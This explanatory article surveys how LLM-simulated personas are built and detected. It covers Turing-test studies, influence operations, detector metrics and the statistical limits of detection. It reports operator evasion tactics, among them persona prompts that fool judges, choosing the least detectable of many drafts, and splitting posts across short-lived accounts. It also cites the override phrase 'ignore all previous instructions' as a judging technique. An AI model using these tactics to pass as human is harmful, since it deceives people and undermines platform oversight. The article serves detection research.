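# Telling LLM-simulated personas from real people and from other machines

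## What is being told apart, and how success is measured

A simulated persona is a consistent fictional person, with a name, a history, opinions and a style, whose words or actions are produced by a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write more text. Designers use simulated personas to test websites before real customers see them, social scientists use them to model online debate, and political groups use them to fill social media with fake people. A persona's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it. Anyone else who encounters the persona, such as a moderator or a survey company, may want to know whether it is a real person. To find out, they need a detector, which here means any procedure, human or automatic, that labels something as human or machine.

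### What a simulated persona consists of

A persona needs a model, a description of the character, a memory and, usually, tools. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, explain that the description must include more than a role, because a label such as "caregiver" does not specify how the character weighs one duty against another or stays the same from one conversation to the next. They propose a description with explicit fields, divided into a persona core and a persona state. The core holds what stays fixed, such as role, lasting traits, values and boundaries, while the state holds what changes, such as current priorities or the standing of a relationship.

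A persona's memory can be stored outside the model. Before each step, the surrounding software selects the relevant records and adds them to the model's input, so a persona can refer to last month's quarrel even though the model has stored nothing about it. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025), which simulates social media conversations, stores each persona's past interactions, what it has learned about the others it dealt with, and the opinions it has formed. A contradiction in a persona's life story may therefore come from a poor memory system and reveal little about the model.

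An agent is a model with tools, so it can browse, post or run commands as well as write. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and control loop. *UXAgent* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete example built for testing websites. A researcher specifies a mix of ages, incomes and other traits, and a language model writes as many personas as the researcher wants. A connector reduces each web page to its visible content and passes that to the agent, which responds with an action such as clicking the search button. The connector then carries out the action in Chrome. The agent has a fast loop that observes, plans and acts, and a slower loop that produces reflections. Both draw on a time-stamped memory.

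Lu and colleagues sent 60 such personas to an online shop to buy a jacket. Those in the lowest income bracket spent $28.41 on average and those in the highest spent $75.34, though average spending did not rise steadily across the brackets in between. Five professional website testers then studied the recordings. They found the shoppers "not like real humans" because their reasoning was too detailed, but still useful for planning a study with real people. The testers knew that the shoppers were simulated, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed this without being told.

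The social bots of the 2010s had far fewer parts. A social bot is a social media account that software runs wholly or partly. In *Social Bots*, Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017) wrote a working Twitter bot in no more than 30 lines of code. It watched for chosen hashtags and answered the sender with a prepared text. They judged that no recipient would take it for a person, since it replied instantly, never paused and could barely analyse what it was replying to. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) describes early bots that mainly posted automatically. In 2011 a team at Texas A&M University caught thousands of bots by setting up a few accounts that posted gibberish, because bots followed these accounts and humans had no reason to.

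The boundary was never perfectly sharp, since Ferrara and colleagues already knew of bots that answered questions and posted at human hours. A programmer had written the rules of those bots in advance, whereas a model's output can determine what a simulated persona does next. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a commercial influence operation in which Claude's output determined when each account would comment on, like or re-share real users' posts, in keeping with the account's political persona.

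### Four questions in one

"Bot" is a poor word for sorting such cases. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) concedes that it has no clear definition, and *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) notes that social scientists use "social bot" as an especially broad and flexible term. Much of the confusion goes away once one separates four questions:

- Is this a human or a machine?
- Which machine is it, that is, which model in which harness?
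- Are these accounts independent of one another?
- Who is the operator?

A case from September 2026 raises all four questions. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, the Tel Aviv company IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts, about 1,000 of which worked, and handed them to autonomous agents. The agents wrote comments using DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Some accounts supported Israel's prime minister and others opposed him, but they were not independent, because IntelEye operated them all. The company says it was conducting defensive research, while the investigation describes an attempt to manipulate debate before an election. Answering the four questions does not settle that dispute about purpose.

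An investigator can often answer only some of these questions. Whether accounts act independently, for example, has no necessary link to whether they are automated. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts that work together while hiding that they do, whoever or whatever runs them. Fifty employees typing by hand in one office would qualify. Conversely, a thousand unconnected people may each ask the same model to polish a post. A detector that scores one message at a time cannot separate these situations. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) therefore adds up the scores of single messages across users, time windows and topics before looking for a campaign.

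Identifying the model does not reveal the operator either, because many operators rent or download the same model. The technical quality of an operation used to hint at who ran it, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this is no longer true of cyber operations, because lone individuals now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The same report describes about 70 news websites that looked like separate local newsrooms. Anthropic knew that the model was its own, Claude. Shared hosting linked the sites to one account, which Anthropic traced to an advertising agency in France, but it could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles. Attribution, which means establishing the model, operator or sponsor behind an activity, can therefore succeed for one of these and fail for another.

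### Mixed cases

The simplest of the four questions, whether something is human or machine, often has no clear answer. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) documents a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted videos about the trade war between the United States and Canada. The videos use faces stolen from real influencers, but the voices and lip movements are artificial, and a model wrote many but not all of the scripts. Steel could not identify the operator beyond concluding that the network almost certainly runs from outside North America.

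Text can also be a mixture, with people editing what models write or models editing what people write. None of the influence operations that OpenAI described disrupting by May 2024 relied on AI-generated content alone. Its investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that the operators were "mixing the two". Two years later, Anthropic found that Russian state-media newsrooms were using Claude as a kind of sub-editor, while professional staff chose the material and published the result. It would be equally misleading to label such an article "machine" or "human".

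Another mixture arises when one person supervises many agents. In the cyber operations that Anthropic examined, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while agents did much of the work in between. In 2017, Grimme and colleagues described the opposite division of labour, in which software handled an account's behaviour and people supplied its words. They tested this with 30 Twitter bots, and the automatic detectors of the time could not significantly distinguish these hybrids from human users. Researchers call an account a cyborg when a person controls it at some times and software at others.

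Honest users use automation as well. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, defines an "agent" in *Your site, your rules* as automated behaviour that acts on a person's behalf, usually in real time and often while someone waits for the result. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) mentions an executive whose browser summarises the news and an enthusiast who automates the purchase of concert tickets. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes Cloudflare as seeing "no meaningful difference" between the assistant that books the tickets and the person who would otherwise book them by hand. A ticket seller worried about bulk buying may disagree, but both would accept that correctly identifying a visitor as a machine does not settle whether to let it in.

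### The kinds of evidence

Detectors draw on five main kinds of evidence.

- Text: word choice and phrasing can differ between people and models, and some developers add a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's output that allows a later test of its origin.
- Account history: the creation date, the profile and the timing of posts show how an account has behaved over months or years.
- The network of accounts: links between accounts, shared infrastructure and near-simultaneous posts can show that they belong together.
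- Browser behaviour: a website can record how a visitor types, scrolls and clicks, and can collect a fingerprint, a set of measurable traits that identifies a browser, a model or a harness.
- Credentials: a visitor can present a digital proof, such as a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one.

Each kind suits some questions better than others. Style alone seldom identifies an operator, and a personhood credential doesn't show who wrote the words its holder pastes into a form. Ferrara and colleagues list six classes of traits for Twitter accounts, and only two of them, content and sentiment, concern the words. The other four describe the profile, the account's contacts, the timing of its activity and how its messages spread.

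### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate is the share of machine cases that a detector correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of human cases that it wrongly flags as machine. Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more machines but also wrongly flags more people. Ferrara and colleagues call false positives the worst type of error, since a platform would rather miss a bot than suspend a real customer. A bank or a polling company may weigh the two errors differently.

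Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random machine case above a random human case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a serious fault. For example, a detector would have an AUROC of 0.9 if it scored one person in ten above every machine, perhaps because those people write very formally, and everybody else below every machine. Any threshold that caught a machine would then also flag at least a tenth of all humans.

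Total variation distance measures how much the two sources differ, independent of any detector. It is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any single event, where 0 means the sources are identical and 1 means they are fully separable. If a certain phrase appears in 30% of a model's posts and 10% of people's posts, the distance is at least 0.2, and some other event may show a larger gap. Being flagged by a detector is also an event, so no detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than this distance. Mathematical limits on detection follow from this bound.

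### Why rare machines are hard to find

Good error rates do not guarantee that a flag is right. Imagine 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are machines, and a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 90 of the 100 machines. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 people, which makes 99. Of the 189 flagged accounts, fewer than half (48%) are machines. The detector has not malfunctioned; people are so numerous that a small share of them outweighs nearly all of the machines. The same detector performs very differently as the mix changes:

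| Machines among 10,000 accounts | Machines flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,500 | 1,350 | 85 | 94% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the point to software that detects intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says that the field still had no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate must be. The same problem arose with Botometer, a widely used tool that scored Twitter accounts. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) explains that the rarer bots are, the higher an account's score must be before one calls it a bot. Botometer therefore offered a second figure that assumed that 15% of accounts were bots, an earlier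 estimate for Twitter as a whole.

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz, 2022) points out that this assumption makes the reasoning circular. The best possible rule labels an account a bot when p(bot) × p(traits | bot) is greater than p(human) × p(traits | human). Here p(bot) is the share of bots in the population, and p(traits | bot) is the probability that a bot would have this account's traits. A researcher who wants to measure the share of bots must therefore already know it to apply the rule.

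In the example of 10,000 accounts, counting flags would give 1.89% machines, nearly double the true 1%. Someone who knows both error rates can correct this by subtracting the false positive rate from the share of accounts flagged, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Here, (1.89 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) gives 1%. The correction works only if the error rates hold for the accounts under study, and rates measured on older bots may not hold for new ones.

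The same arithmetic applies to human reports. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 of 305 accounts were bots and participants could report any account they suspected. A single report raised the chance that an account was a bot from 26% to only 47%. If one or more reports count as a flag, participants flagged 42 of the 80 bots (a true positive rate of about 53%) and 35 of the 225 people (a false positive rate of about 16%). At those rates, if machines made up 1% of accounts, as in the example of 10,000, about 3% of flags would be right.

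### Four views

There are four competing views on how to respond. The first is that people can no longer recognise simulated people, and its supporters cite experiments in which judges mistook a model for the human. The second is that machine text can still be detected, at least by a good detector with enough text to measure. The third is that proof of origin should replace detection, with people, agents or content carrying evidence of where they come from. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) examines proof-of-humanity systems with this aim. The fourth is that conduct and effects matter more than authorship. Cloudflare takes this position on web traffic, and *On the Ethical Considerations of Generative Agents* (Diamond and Banerjee, 2024) leans towards it, suggesting that looking for scams, attacks and misinformation may work better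 than looking for AI.

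## The view that simulated people can no longer be recognised

The strongest evidence for this view comes from live conversation, where a judge can ask anything and follow up on a suspicious answer. Alan Turing proposed a game of this kind in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. For simulated personas, the game is useful because it measures how often a model deceives a person who is looking for a machine, though philosophers still dispute its value as a test of intelligence.

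### The three-party test

In the three-party Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the judge that they are human, and the judge then has to decide which one is. The judge knows that exactly one witness is a machine and can compare their answers. The two-party version has only one witness, so the judge has nothing to compare and may misjudge witnesses by suspecting almost everyone or almost no one.

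Early tests of language models often used the two-party version. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games at best, and real people in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a controlled experiment with five-minute conversations, reported 54% for GPT-4, 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges in the 2024 experiment therefore flagged GPT-4 as a machine 46% of the time (the true positive rate) and real people 33% of the time (the false positive rate). At those rates, if 1% of accounts in a population were machines, about 1.4% of flags would be right, which is hardly better than picking accounts at random.

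Jones and Bergen (2026) then ran the harder, three-party version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The preprint appeared in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published the paper in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen and started both, and each side could send only one message at a time. After at most five minutes, the judge chose the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Nobody told the judges whether they were right.

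Four programs played the machine witness in 1,023 games: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each tested with two prompts. The plain prompt contained an explanation of the game, an instruction to pass for human, and background such as recent news. The persona prompt added the character of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human, including in a later experiment with 15-minute games.

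| Machine witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

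Across both groups in the five-minute games, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa with the persona 56% of the time. Without the persona, these shares fell to 36% and 38%. They chose GPT-4o 21% of the time, slightly less than ELIZA at 23%. ELIZA was included as a check on the judges, who usually rejected it, so guessing does not explain their failure against GPT-4.5.

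Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, whereas they should pick a perfect imitation only half the time. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so the conversations with GPT-4.5 must have differed from those with people. Judges responded to the difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human. They add that real people might have done as well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. The result is therefore good evidence that people fail to recognise a simulated person, but much weaker evidence that simulated people are indistinguishable from real ones.

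The 73% result depends on the persona prompt. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and these models after a preliminary comparison of five prompts and seven models, so the result applies to a well-chosen combination and is little evidence about a chatbot set up carelessly. But an operator who wants to deceive can run the same kind of comparison. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen added that models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

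### Longer conversations

The typical five-minute conversation had only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games with 205 Prolific participants, all lasting the full 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Judges chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games, a lead that was only marginally significant. Both the model and the time limit had changed, so the cause of the drop from GPT-4.5's figure is unclear. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's rate fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in 15-minute games. The extra time may help judges a little, but a gap of that size could also be chance.

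Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, reached the opposite conclusion. They seated participants in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, set no time limit and excluded computer scientists and philosophers. Judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. The team also ran the comparison Turing had proposed, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and judges were right in only 16 of 37 games.

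Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes of language models. Their data offer little support for this, since the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and the judge was right in all of the few games that ended within five minutes. The model and its prompt more likely explain the difference. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and was prompted to use formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. GPT-4o without a persona also lost about four in five games against real people.

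A Finnish experiment removed the time limit too, and its judges did no better than chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) had 36 people play in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. A judge wrote a question, saw one answer from another participant and one from the model, and gave a final verdict after at least three questions. Seventeen final verdicts were right (47%), 16 were wrong (44%) and three were undecided (8%). Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that judges would win, because models are trained on relatively little Finnish and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language.

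The researchers also had ChatGPT write its own role prompt from the same description of the experiment that participants received, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human answer. Newer models can apparently work out much of what Bergen thought they needed to be told. However, the estimate comes from only 36 games, so the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. They may have had a modest skill, but they were not near-perfect like the judges in New Zealand.

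### Group discussions

Most people who encounter a persona on social media just read its posts, often in a thread with many others. They seldom question it directly. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) took real discussions from Reddit and had Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o write a replacement for each, with the same number of comments in the same structure. Participants saw the real and artificial discussions side by side. Across 1,205 judgements, the 203 participants picked the real one 61% of the time (56% against Llama and 66% against GPT-4o). The models had instructions to behave like Reddit users, but no individual personas.

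Longer threads did not reliably help readers. Accuracy peaked at eight comments and was close to chance at 16, perhaps because readers lost concentration, though only the eight-comment figure differed significantly from that for a single comment. Bouleimen and colleagues point out that the 39% error rate exceeds the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test. Guessing is a better baseline than that 30%, and these readers did better than guessing. *Who are you?* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models imitate particular people, notes that the 30% comes from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000 and was never his criterion.

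An older experiment, University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, gave participants more time. People and model-driven bots discussed politics on a private copy of the social network Mastodon, in three rounds of four days each. The participants knew that bots were present and had to say after each round which accounts were bots. Even after four days of contact, they were wrong 58% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between two witnesses, because the success rate of guessing among many accounts depends on how many of them are bots.

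### What human judges rely on

People mostly investigate a suspected machine by chatting with it. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% of games and explored opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To explain their verdicts, judges most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some could only report a gut feeling.

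Judges' popular approaches were not very successful. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst, possibly because training data contain so much writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions with a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did either, and those who did may have been more skilful in general, which may explain some of their success. Verdicts also tended to be right when judges based them on how directly a witness handled questions, or on a witness not knowing something that any AI should know.

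The Finnish judges made a similar mistake. Half of them began by judging language, looking for slang, grammar and typos. One decided because a comma was missing and a word form was colloquial. When judges relied on language, wrong verdicts outnumbered right ones by 35 percentage points. When they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes, right verdicts led by 14 points. Segersven and Henttonen sorted games by the judge's reasoning, not by the question asked, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding about human experiences. A judge may ask about a childhood memory and then decide by the spelling. When judges reasoned about what language models can and cannot do, right verdicts led by 29 points, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

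The cues also go out of date. In *A moral Turing test*, a study of written justifications for moral and other choices, participants guessed better than chance but with less than 75% accuracy, and length, typos and first-person pronouns influenced their guesses. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's answers to a set of questions were longer than people's but GPT-5's were not, so length was no longer a reliable clue. Human judges still gave weight to it, and made little use of the dense punctuation and scarcity of typos that did distinguish GPT-5's text.

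Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants how they had recognised the artificial Reddit threads and analysed the answers of the 58 people who had scored at least 80%. These people mostly mentioned style, especially a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour. But participants made only about six judgements each. If every participant had the same 61% chance of being right each time, about a quarter of them, or some 50 people, would have scored at least 80% by luck. Most of the 58 may therefore be no better at the task than anyone else, and the cues they mentioned may be no better either.

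### Whether machines judge better

A judge can fail to tell machine text from human text because nothing in the text separates them, or because something does and the judge misses it. Zhao and colleagues call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout, and designed an experiment to distinguish them. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. The researchers kept only correct answers and paired each machine answer with a human one. Then 3,824 people judged one pair each, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged pairs.

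A simple statistical classifier that used traits such as length, punctuation and typos separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. People used less of the available information with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues measured their performance as d′, a sensitivity score on which zero means guessing. People's score fell from 1.36 against GPT-4 to 0.77 against GPT-5 when they had to pick the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when judging text from its own generation of models.

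GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. For example, its explanations described greater detail as a sign of AI, but it had tended to attribute more detailed answers to humans. A moderator who asked such a model to justify a ban could therefore receive a plausible but false account of the decision. The experiment is also limited as evidence about personas, because nobody had told the models to imitate people when writing their answers.

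*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could identify the human witness in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, in which models tried to pass as human. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in word choice, was right 89% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 76%. The people who questioned the witnesses in these conversations had been right 55% of the time.

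Persona prompts reduced the accuracy of both language models and human judges. Opus 4.6 fell from 96% on witnesses without a persona to 59% on those with one, GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%, and human judges fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the persona altered the features that people and language models use but left the statistical pattern of the text intact. However, GPTZero is much better at detecting text from large language models than at detecting machines in general. It identified ELIZA in only 59% of pairs, while both language models did so in every pair.

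This is the most direct evidence that machines can fool human judges and still be detectable, since the conversations that misled people contained enough evidence for software to identify most of the models. It does not show that the software would work on social media, where it could not rely on exactly one of two witnesses being a machine. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77% when it had to label single conversations. If it erred equally often on people and machines, and machines made up 1% of accounts, only about 3% of the accounts it flagged would be machines. The judges' probing questions may also have drawn out more evidence than ordinary conversation would, and the software was newer than the models it had to identify.

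Other comparisons give mixed results. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human and 10 AI judges, on tasks that ranged from conversation to naming the objects in a picture. According to Harvard's account of such tests, simple trained classifiers did better than people on most tasks, and on word association they caught 91% of machine answers, against 47% for human judges. Bouleimen and colleagues also cite a purely computational study that still found differences in emotion and style between models' and people's replies on social media.

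Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports another study from October 2026, in which seven general chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, likewise describes current models as failing to tell people from AI. The chatbots may have judged almost everyone to be human, in which case they would also have rarely mistaken real people for AI. A forced choice between two transcripts prevents this, which could explain part of the contrast with Opus 4.6. Without a count of real people mistaken for AI, the result does not provide an error rate comparable to the others.

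### What the judges lacked

A Turing test deliberately hides almost everything except the words. The judge cannot see when an account was created, which other accounts share its infrastructure or how its user moves a mouse. In the university's article, Jones advises people who meet strangers online to be much less sure that they are talking to a human. The experiments support this advice for anyone who has only a chat window, but they do not test whether a platform with months of records about an account could tell the difference.

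The judges also lacked training, and whether training would help is still uncertain. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 game, people who knew more about language models or had played more rounds detected AI more accurately. In the three-party experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy, and the number of games played predicted it among Prolific participants but not among students. In Zhao and colleagues' two tasks, frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, and relied on punctuation and typos instead of length, but they were no better at picking out the human answer.

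Shared experience may help people recognise a machine more than familiarity with chatbots does. In the five-minute games, the San Diego students mistook each program for the human less often than Prolific participants did, possibly because they could ask about campus slang or places to have lunch. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over their fellow students in 69% of games. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model's answers got the slang and the facts right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

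None of this is training in the ordinary sense, because someone can use a chatbot every day without ever finding out which of their guesses about strangers were correct. Jones and Bergen note that they did not test judges with expertise in AI or psychology, rewards for accuracy, practice with feedback, or conversations of an hour or more. A training course would naturally start with their results on bizarre remarks and attempts to override instructions, but an operator could prepare a persona for those too.

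## The view that machine text still gives itself away

Supporters of the second view expect software to recognise machine text well beyond the Turing test transcripts, even where readers cannot.

### Replies on social media

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They collected real replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit and had nine downloadable models answer the same messages in one sentence each, in the style of the same users. Eight of the models were small, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, was about ten times larger. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on equal numbers of human and machine replies, so guessing would be right half the time.

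When the prompt described the user's interests and style, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Leaving the description out made little difference, just as personas had hardly affected GPTZero's accuracy on the Turing test transcripts. Giving the model examples of the user's earlier replies, or related posts, made the machine replies harder to detect. When the researchers combined such aids and picked the least detectable of 20 drafts, the classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time.

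Emotional tone was the most lasting giveaway. The models came to use hashtags and emojis much as people do, but a reply's toxicity score, which measures how hostile or insulting it is, remained a strong clue and became more important on X and Reddit. The remaining differences in subject matter and feeling mostly concerned positive emotion on X and Bluesky and negative emotion on Reddit. Average word length was a minor clue at first but became the best one on all three platforms.

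As machine replies became harder to detect, they also became less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. Pagan and colleagues scored this similarity on a scale where 1 means identical, and on Reddit the typical score fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Among the 20 drafts, the one closest in meaning was also the least detectable only 5% to 10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%. This is a serious problem for a social scientist who wants a stand-in for a particular person. It limits a deceptive operator much less, because an invented persona has no real reply to match and only needs a plausible one.

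Later studies confirm parts of this picture. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025, continue the reply histories of X users who discussed German or American politics. A classifier then sorted replies by source: people, the model as released, or a version given extra training on such replies. Its performance was measured by F1, which combines how much of a category a classifier finds with how often its labels are right, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.80 in English and 0.83 in German on the released model's replies, but only 0.64 and 0.69 on those from the version with extra training. The released model used more conjunctions than people did and expressed positive emotions more often.

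It is less clear whether larger models are harder to detect. In Pagan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B was no harder to detect than smaller Llama models. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) found that every detector they tried performed worse on text from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model than on text from a small Gemma model. But these models come from different developers, so size may not be the cause. None of the three studies tested the strongest commercial models, so their results apply best to an operator who downloads a model, as IntelEye did.

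### The limit for a single text

No detector can find a difference that does not exist. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUROC of the best possible detector, where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the rule that the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. Each threshold of a detector gives one point in a square with sides of length 1, with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. The AUROC is the area under the curve through these points. The best possible curve starts at height TV and rises diagonally until it reaches the top. The triangle above it has two sides of length 1 − TV, and subtracting its area from 1 gives the formula. If TV is 0.1, the triangle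 has an area of 0.405, so the AUROC is at most 0.595, which is only slightly better than guessing.

The formula does not give the value of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that this distance may shrink as models improve, or when someone trains a model to imitate a particular group. They support this with simulated data and estimates, but concede that the exact distance is hard to estimate from text samples.

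A classifier's accuracy sets a minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, because when half the texts come from machines, accuracy cannot exceed 1/2 + TV/2. The 70% to 80% accuracy on the best-disguised replies in Pagan and colleagues' experiment therefore implies a TV of at least 0.4 to 0.6. At a TV of 0.4, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.82. A detector that good could justify a closer look at an account, but not suspending someone over one reply.

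### What many posts add

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but reject the pessimistic conclusion. Their example is a Twitter account, from which an investigator can usually collect many posts. If human and machine posts differ at all, the distance between a collection of human posts and a collection of machine posts approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow.

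Suppose a trait appears in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human posts, and nothing else differs, so TV is 0.1. A detector that sees one post and calls it machine-written if it has the trait is right 55% of the time. In 100 posts, a machine account shows the trait 55 times on average and a human account 45 times, with a standard deviation of about 5 for each. A cut-off at 50 is therefore one standard deviation from either average, which makes the detector right about 84% of the time. With 400 posts, the averages are 220 and 180, the standard deviation is about 10, and a cut-off at 200 makes the detector right about 98% of the time.

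Even 98% is not enough when machines are rare, as the table shows.

| Posts per account | Accuracy | Share of flags that are right if 1% of accounts are machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1% |
| 100 | 84% | 5% |
| 400 | 98% | 31% |
| 900 | 99.9% | 89% |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the number of texts needed grows with 1/TV². In the example, halving the gap between 55% and 45% would quadruple the number of posts needed for the same accuracy.

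The calculation makes three assumptions, one of which is that posts are independent, so each adds new evidence. Posts in a single campaign often share a prompt, a topic and a thread, so 400 of them may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent posts. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for dependent texts.

The calculation also requires each account to have a single author. If a person writes half of a machine account's posts, the trait appears in only 50% of them. This halves the gap from human accounts, so the detector needs four times as many posts.

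Finally, the difference must be stable. An operator who changes models may change the trait. People also vary around their 45% average. Someone who naturally uses the trait in 55% of their posts looks like a machine, and reading more of their posts increases the detector's confidence in the wrong answer.

An operator can keep the detector from getting the long record it needs by spreading posts across many short-lived accounts. If the same 400 posts come from 80 accounts with five posts each, the detector's accuracy for each account is about 59%, barely better than for a single post. An investigator who knew that the 80 accounts belonged together could pool their posts and get back to 98%. But linking the accounts requires evidence beyond the posts themselves, such as shared infrastructure or timing.

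Pooling scores across an account's posts considerably improves detection on real accounts. Trokhymovych and colleagues built a training set of 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages in 17 languages. Each generated message imitated a particular Reddit or Telegram user in a particular discussion. They tested their detectors on Fox8-23, a collection of Twitter accounts that includes bots run with language models. The best AUROC for a single post was about 0.72. Averaging the scores of 20 posts per account raised it to about 0.97.

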